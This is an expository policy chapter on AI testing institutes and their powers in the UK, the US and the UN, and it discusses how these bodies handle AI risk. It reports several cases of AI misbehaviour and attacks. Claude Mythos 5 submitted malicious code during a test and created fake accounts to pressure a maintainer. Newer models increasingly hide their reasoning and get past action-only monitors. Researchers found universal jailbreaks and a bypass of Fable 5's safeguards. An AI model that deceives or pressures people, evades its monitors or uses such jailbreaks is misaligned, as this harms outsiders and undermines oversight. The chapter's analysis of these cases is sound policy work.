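A company that cooperates can show testers much more than an ordinary customer would see. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described giving the institute prototypes of its safeguards, details of its internal policies and a version of a model without the usual refusals. With that version, testers can measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past every safeguard. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the company changed some of its safeguards in response.

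How long testers have also matters. Suppose they find serious weaknesses in a certain type of model at random, once every 100 hours on average. The chance of finding none in *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/100), or about 61% after 50 hours and 5% after 300. Finding nothing in a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure. Under a voluntary system, the company helps decide how long testers get, so it influences how strong the evidence can be.

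### The dispute of June 2026

In June 2026 members of the House of Lords questioned the government about two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had become unavailable worldwide after the US government intervened. One peer said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that could expose dangerous information, and that Anthropic had released "the model" anyway. The peer asked for a law letting the institute delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

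The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch, but neither confirmed nor denied that it had found the weaknesses. The government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves. Asked about new powers, the minister said that sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks. Another peer described Fable as Mythos with guardrails and asked whether Anthropic was closing a way around them. The minister said that the institute gives developers feedback and publishes its findings.

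The peer's account is plausible, because the institute has often found such weaknesses. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, said its experts had found a "universal jailbreak" in every system they tested. A universal jailbreak gets a model to comply with a wide range of requests it should refuse. A rule against selling any model in which testers had found a weakness would have blocked all of those systems.

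The Lords debate did not establish whether Anthropic fixed the weaknesses before launch, added other protection, or knowingly accepted them, so it does not settle whether the company acted irresponsibly. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that an earlier finding, a universal jailbreak, had led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of merely blocking that technique. That makes a fix in 2026 more believable but does not show that one happened.

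The government could have said whether the institute reported a serious weakness, whether the developer fixed it before launch, and whether the institute tested the fix, all without publishing the technique. Parliament could then have judged whether cooperation was working without learning anything useful to an attacker. Ministers can have good security reasons for keeping findings secret, but secrecy also protects companies that ignore warnings and governments that let them do so.

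Even if the peer was right about everything, the institute had no power to stop the release. British ministers could press Anthropic privately or warn others about the danger. They had given such a warning two months earlier, when Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do hacking work that once required rare expertise. Such advice can help a company defend its computers, but it does little to protect the public from a weapon that a model helped to make.

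### What the institute has told ministers

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave officials results from two years of tests. Models completed fewer than 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model able to complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. Safeguards also improved. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

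That last comparison is useful because it gives governments a quantity they could set a limit on, rather than a label of "safe" or "unsafe". A minister might require safeguards that withstand 100 hours of expert attack. But the institute's tests could not determine that number, because it depends on how much harm a successful attacker could do and how much inconvenience legitimate users should accept. The report did not make policy recommendations. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the findings as evidence that Britain was building the scientific capability to understand AI systems as they evolve.

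A year later, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reported that one of the main safety techniques was becoming less reliable. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, but the report found that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

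This should concern anyone writing rules for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If a parliament required developers to check an agent's reasoning for signs of deception, the agent could pass more easily as its reasoning became less informative, even if it deceived people just as often. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading visible reasoning, so the parliament could not simply require a substitute.

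The institute's directors sent its broader conclusion to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also wrote that AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

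Burnham read out the main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors thought, with great uncertainty, that without a change of direction AI capabilities "could advance faster" than people's ability to supervise and control them. Few expert warnings reach a head of government and Parliament so fast. But a minister can't tell from the word "could" whether the directors meant a 5% or a 50% chance. The climate panel's standard scales for confidence and likelihood would have made this clearer.

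Burnham responded with principles on human control, transparency, independent verification and sharing the benefits of AI, and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact when Britain leads the group in 2027. In December *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham had indicated these international principles should come before a British AI bill. The institute had told the government what engineers cannot promise, but it gained no power to act on the warning.

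### An accident in the institute's own testing

In July 2026, during one of the institute's cyber tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In August, the British weekly newspaper Eastern Eye reported that models in recent AISI tests had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions without being told to.

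In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which its researchers replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when they told it that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said such an attack would be harmful when they asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing the test.

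Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also reported that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Those conditions make the episode weaker evidence of how the model would behave in an ordinary product. They also show that government testing can endanger outsiders and that the institute needs someone to check its precautions.

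The institute deserves credit for publishing a detailed account of an embarrassing failure, and it mentioned the incident again in its December article on monitoring. But it investigated itself and chose what to publish and when, much as a company would. An investigation by outsiders with access to the full records would have been more credible, like the check of Harvard's air pollution data that the Health Effects Institute arranged.

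### Ten gaps and one missing definition

Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, which fall into four groups:

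| What the UK lacks | Gaps the committee identified |
|---|---|
| A decision about risk | Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| Reliable information | Legal powers to obtain models; independent checks of safety claims; compulsory incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| Ways to prevent harm | Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models; evidence of safety before release; power to restrict or halt a model; stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
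| Remedies afterwards | Adequate rules on liability and redress |

The committee was right to start with the missing definitions, because several of the other remedies depend on them. If ministers gained the power to halt a model but had no stated threshold, they would have to improvise one during each crisis. The institute's staff would come under pressure to supply it, and a test result could become a political decision without anyone admitting it. The committee says that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society accepts and which safeguards it requires, with research institutions informing that decision.

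The government could address some of the other gaps before it agrees how much risk is tolerable. For example, it could require companies to report serious incidents, or protect employees who disclose them. These measures would also give it better evidence for choosing a threshold. Irreversible releases are more urgent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and the government cannot recall every copy.

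The committee thought one new law would not be enough and proposed combining targeted regulation with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for action that September. The chair of the Commons science committee had also asked, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

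### Whether the institute should have legal powers

Ministers have argued for building expertise before making detailed rules. Narayan took this position in February 2026 in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, where he also expressed doubts about static regulation (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The institute's record gives the argument some support. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with recruiting leading technical staff into government for lower pay than companies offer.

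The institute's voluntary status may have helped it gain access to companies' work and recruit researchers. A company can more comfortably show unfinished safeguards to a research partner than to an inspector who might fine it. Researchers who want to investigate new problems may also be less willing to join an agency that mostly handles licences and appeals. If Parliament simply turned the institute into a regulator, companies might send lawyers to meetings and hand over only what the law required.

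But it is unclear whether legal powers would destroy this cooperation, because the institute has never had them. The companies may cooperate partly because they value the institute's expertise, which would remain useful to them under a new law. They may also be cooperating to avoid regulation, in which case a government that permanently ruled it out would lose much of its bargaining strength.

The stronger objection to relying on goodwill is that a company can withdraw when the findings would hurt it most. A developer that suspects a serious problem with its model has more reason to avoid testing than one whose model is safe. Competition makes this worse, because a careful company could lose weeks to testing while a rival launches. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective, but they write that its reliance on early access has come under threat.

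Britain could separate the power to obtain evidence about AI from the power to punish, as it already does in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has the legal power to collect wreckage and records and question witnesses, but it does not license airlines or prosecute pilots. It makes safety recommendations, and the organizations that receive them must say what they will do or explain why they will do nothing. The aviation regulator decides which rules to enforce.

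A similar law for AI could guarantee the institute access to the most capable models for a minimum period before their release in Britain. It could also require developers to respond to serious findings in writing and tell ministers if they intend to release the model anyway. A separate regulator, which some researchers have proposed, could then use a threshold approved by Parliament to decide whether to delay the release. The institute would continue to provide expert evidence, and companies could appeal against the regulator's decision without every test leading to a court case.

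This arrangement would cost money and could still damage cooperation, since companies would know that a test might eventually lead to a ban. The regulator would also need enough experts to understand the findings, and few are available to hire. But the present system gives the final decision to the company that profits from the release, which is hard to justify when the risk also falls on people who never agreed to take it.

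British law would have limited reach. The committee notes that most leading developers are based in the United States and China. Britain could set conditions for selling their models to British customers, as the EU does, but a developer might withhold a model from Britain and release it elsewhere. Withholding it would protect people in Britain from some of its failures, but not from a cyberattack launched with it from abroad.

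### Working with other countries' institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of public bodies that study AI safety. The founding members, who first met in San Francisco that November, were the UK, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. The network included bodies with quite different jobs, such as the EU AI Office, which enforces the law, and the UK institute, which has no law to enforce.

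The network tries to make test results comparable. In an early joint exercise, institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in their methods could change the results. Suppose one institute measures harmful answers in 2% of attempts and another, using slightly different instructions, measures 5%. With a limit of 3%, the model would pass in one country and fail in the other, even if both governments wanted the same level of protection. The institutes therefore need to agree on the test before their governments can meaningfully share a threshold.

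In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes what they can do together more accurately than "safety institutes" did. They can compare methods and share findings, but they cannot require a company to provide a model or a member government to act on a bad result.

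The AI Security Institute also announced a deeper partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. It released parts of its evaluation software, which smaller institutes can use instead of building their own. But if every institute uses the same tools, they may all miss the same dangers, so some independent testing is worth the extra effort.

Burnham's proposed G20 compact would involve governments with the authority to set limits, including those of the United States and China. Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. G20 leaders are not due to meet until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act.

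## The US center for AI standards and the earlier Office of Technology Assessment

Britain's AI Security Institute advises the ministers who fund it. In the United States, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the legislature until 1995. Congress created the OTA in 1972, after years of voting on subjects such as missile defence and supersonic airliners while most of the government's technical experts worked for the president. The federal center that now tests AI models is also part of the executive branch, and in 2026 members of Congress have had to write letters asking why it no longer publishes its results.

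### An office that both parties controlled

Six senators and six representatives sat on OTA's board, with seats split equally between the two parties regardless of which had the majority in Congress. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the senior member of the minority party, and the board decided which large studies went ahead.

For each report, OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel of specialists and people with a stake in the answer, such as manufacturers and environmental campaigners. Panel members criticized drafts but did not have to agree on the text, so OTA avoided the line-by-line bargaining of the climate panel. A finished report usually set out several options for Congress and the likely consequences of each, without recommending any.

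OTA could still tell politicians what engineers were unable to deliver. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote in a 1984 paper for OTA that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect shield was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation" or of national policy. The mention of national policy came close to a recommendation, and it is hard to report a limit on something a president has promised without appearing to take a side. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it.

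### Neutrality as a way to survive

The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA became neutral to survive. In its first years, many Republicans saw it as a tool of Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chair. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, built a reputation for even-handedness. OTA served both parties and many committees, and any of them could damage it if it favoured their opponents. Withholding recommendations was therefore the safest course. An expert office that serves only a president has a different incentive, because a president gains most from analysts who help advance the administration's programme.

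On this account, an office's neutrality depends more on how many overseers it answers to than on how principled its experts are. OTA's accountability also differed from the double accountability in Guston's definition of a boundary organization, because OTA answered to two political parties, while the scientists on its panels could complain in public but had no power over its budget or director.

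Congress stopped funding OTA anyway. In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers for the first time in 40 years, having promised to cut spending, and their leaders wanted to start with Congress itself. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Bimber argues that neutrality had kept OTA from making powerful enemies but also gave few members a strong reason to fight for it. OTA mainly served committees, which were losing power to party leaders, and many new members had never used its work. Critics also complained that its reports took too long. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the Senate refused, and OTA closed in September 1995.

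Bimber's strategy of neutrality probably did protect OTA from partisan attack, since the office lasted through two changes of party control in the Senate, in 1981 and 1987. But the closure shows that neutrality offered much less protection from leaders who wanted a visible saving and thought they could get advice elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since taken over some of the work. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could restart OTA by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

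### From "Safety" to "Super Intelligence"

President Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week as the Bletchley Park summit. It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and mostly does not regulate. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

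In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff that the center would be industry's "primary point of contact". The center kept testing models, including foreign ones. That September it reported that the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A buyer could use such a result without knowing the center's politics.

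In autumn 2026 the center was given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed Trump's order that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). According to an Associated Press report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

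The vacancy goes back to April, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced Burns within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. The *Washington Post*, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that the White House had realized Burns once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

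The center stopped publishing reports in June. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who told it to stop, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Gizmodo summarized. A week earlier, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and some officials thought this duplicated the center's work.

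Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish where possible and citing the value of its work on DeepSeek (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the blocked reports, the loss of two directors, and the removal of documents about the center's testing agreements with companies.

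### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money.

The hopeful reading is reasonable. The UK institute also works closely with its head of government, and its warning about inadequate safety techniques reached the Prime Minister and then a parliamentary committee within a day. The US center, with $10 million and no permanent director, would benefit from a powerful patron.

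But the British institute publishes much of its work, so outsiders can compare what ministers say with what the testers found. If the American center reports privately to one office, outsiders can't tell whether its findings are influencing the White House or the reverse. An informal arrangement also leaves no public document stating what the White House may ask for or change. Bimber would expect experts in this position to become loyal rather than neutral. The evidence so far shows that the center has lost its main way of proving that nobody has altered its results, but it doesn't establish that anyone has.

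### The directive of June 2026

The harm from that silence became clear in a dispute over two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company released on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch and received its approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

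Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Their report sent the White House scrambling to respond, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Friday 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

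Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. The letter relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the legal theory novel. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it control remote access. A court could disagree with the law firm's analysis, but officials were clearly extending rules written for shipments and blueprints to a chatbot. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

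The government published no technical evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had also not released the order or its reasons, which encouraged speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic. The company had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

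Nearly everything the public learned about the flaw therefore came from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

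Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reported that it had since given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Press accounts summarized by Mayer Brown were more alarming, describing access to abilities such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. An independent tester could have told the public which description was right.

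At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, denied that the directive came from a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he named the center (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can have a serious gap, and the center may have reached its view only after 12 June. The center has published nothing that would let anyone check either statement.

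### What counts as too dangerous

The dispute was partly about values. Anthropic compared Fable with other models on the market and asked what an attacker would gain. Officials could reasonably have asked instead whether others might find a wider gap in Fable's safeguards, since one company's researchers had found one within three days of the launch. The model behind those safeguards could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert. How much weight to give the possibility of a wider gap depends on how bad a successful attack would be and how much disruption is tolerable to prevent it. No law or published rule specified the threshold Lutnick should use.

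Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to score each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

A common score would help officials and companies talk about the same flaw, and it could become a boundary object. Officials would still have to decide what score justifies a recall. Companies are also drafting the scale on which others will judge their products, so outsiders should review the weight given to each criterion.

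The Commerce Department lifted the directive in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organizations to use Mythos again, citing "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

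Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each try would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. The danger also depends on what the answers contain, and Anthropic says those that get through are too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests too, and no one asked users or Congress whether that tradeoff was worthwhile.

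The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for research. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That is a reasonable standard, and the June directive met almost none of it. The directive did show that the US government can stop a model, which the UK institute can't. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route in the president's order.

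### A framework that outsiders cannot read

That voluntary route is a testing framework that the 2 June order required by 1 August. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The practice had in effect begun before the framework existed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick partly reversed the directive.

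Officials finished the framework on time but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House briefed large developers privately. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Most developers of open-source models were in that position, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published.

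CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the national cyber director's office then declined to hand over the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the test questions secret is justified, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass, and foreign hackers could learn what American agencies can detect. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. The government could keep the questions classified and still publish who decides, by what deadline, on what kinds of evidence and with what right of appeal. The order also tells the Treasury and the security agencies to set the threshold at which the process covers a model. If they keep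 that threshold secret, Congress can't judge whether it is too high, and a small developer can't tell whether the process covers its model.

Trump added a second voluntary arrangement in September, when he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. By November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

### The remedies on offer

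By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit research group, has instead suggested that a federal clearinghouse oversee private auditors.

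| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator with power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The regulator has to judge each model before the public can use it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
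| Clearinghouse | A neutral body accredits auditors and assigns them to developers | Depends on fees that companies choose to pay; the core proposals include no power over releases |

The bills would fix the most obvious fault of the June directive by giving the government a legal power meant for AI. A company would know which office could stop a release, and a court would have a statute to apply. Schiff's bill goes furthest by putting the burden of proof on the developer before release, much as a drug company must persuade the FDA before it sells a drug. But the FDA can rely on trials in patients, while an AI regulator would have much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

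Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would be convenient because the center's testers are already there, but it would also leave the regulator under the secretary who signed the June letter. A new power to block models would not by itself require anyone to publish the reasons for using it. Congress could require the regulator to release a summary of the evidence within a fixed time and state whether its own testers agreed with the decision. The EPA must similarly explain why when it departs from its science advisers' advice.

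The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) starts from doubt that a federal agency can stay neutral, citing two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent. The federation expects agencies' technical oversight to become less neutral, so it proposes that the government supervise private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself.

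Its best idea is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its staff are honest. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors instead, a harsh report does less harm to an auditor's chances of future work. Similarly, the Health Effects Institute takes money from carmakers but picks the researchers itself. The idea has met resistance elsewhere, however. After inflated credit ratings contributed to the financial crisis, the US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign rating agencies to the banks whose products they rated. The final law required a study instead, and regulators never adopted the scheme.

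Congress could sensibly combine the clearinghouse with the bills, because the clearinghouse would produce more trustworthy evidence and the bills would let someone act on it. The clearinghouse would still need protection from the political pressure that its designers fear, because the government would oversee it. A board split equally between the parties, like OTA's, would make it answerable to both. But the board might deadlock, which would be a bigger problem for a body that has to assign auditors before a launch than for one that writes reports.

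None of these proposals yet states how much risk the public should accept, and members of Congress would need advice before deciding. They now depend heavily on the executive branch for test results on unreleased models. A revived OTA could examine those results under confidentiality and describe the burdens that different risk thresholds would impose and the harms they would prevent, without recommending a threshold. But its old reports often took more than a year, and AI models now change within months, so it would have to work much faster.

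Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards. Democrats take the majority in January, but Trump could veto any of the bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law would probably need either his agreement or far more Republican support than the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer.

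## The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

Most countries have no institute that can test a frontier model. Two international projects each try to give all governments the same summary of the research. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a newer United Nations body with a wider subject. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

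### A report that governments asked for but do not edit

At Bletchley Park, 30 nations agreed to support an independent report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it creates. The UK government says that academics wrote the first full edition and that neither industry nor governments influenced its content. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers, who comment on drafts along with civil society groups and AI companies. Bengio and the writers consider all the comments and decide which to accept, so governments lack the power they have at the climate panel to block a sentence. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations.

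An interim edition came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, followed by full editions in January 2025 for the Paris summit and February 2026 for the New Delhi summit. Even a yearly report can quickly fall out of date. The writers finished the 2025 edition in early December 2024, but before it was published, OpenAI announced much better results on hard reasoning tests from its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team published two shorter updates later in 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. Bengio was asked in New Delhi what had changed in a year, and he pointed to AI agents that work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

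When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement instead of settling it by vote. The 2025 edition, for example, reported that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest, and it stops a majority of the writers from hiding what the rest believe. But a minister can't tell from it how many experts hold each view, or what probability "likely" stands for.

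### How the UN created its panel

UN members agreed in 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The panel writes a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and can add "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. It may not cover military uses of AI. The panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups that the same resolution created.

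The resolution says little about how the panel should work, partly because the negotiators could not agree. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Both sides readily agreed that technology companies should have no undue influence, and both wanted to limit UN agencies, which compete with each other for money and mandates, to a supporting role.

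The negotiators settled for a vague text, and the AI panel had to invent its own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. At the climate panel, member governments decide such rules. Oweke notes that most of the AI panel's members knew little about UN procedure.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men. The list included two members each from the United States and China.

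In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and, the Inquirer reports, complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

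The American vote against the panel could not stop it, but it was a bad start, because the panel needs the US government, which has the most power over frontier developers, to read its work. The vote also makes it easier for American officials to dismiss findings they dislike.

At their first meeting, in March, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, told them that their assessments should be independent of any government, company or institution, "including the United Nations". The previous month he had said that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). That promised too much, because the panel's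 job is to summarize research, which can tell governments whether engineers know how to keep AI under human control but can't supply the method.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

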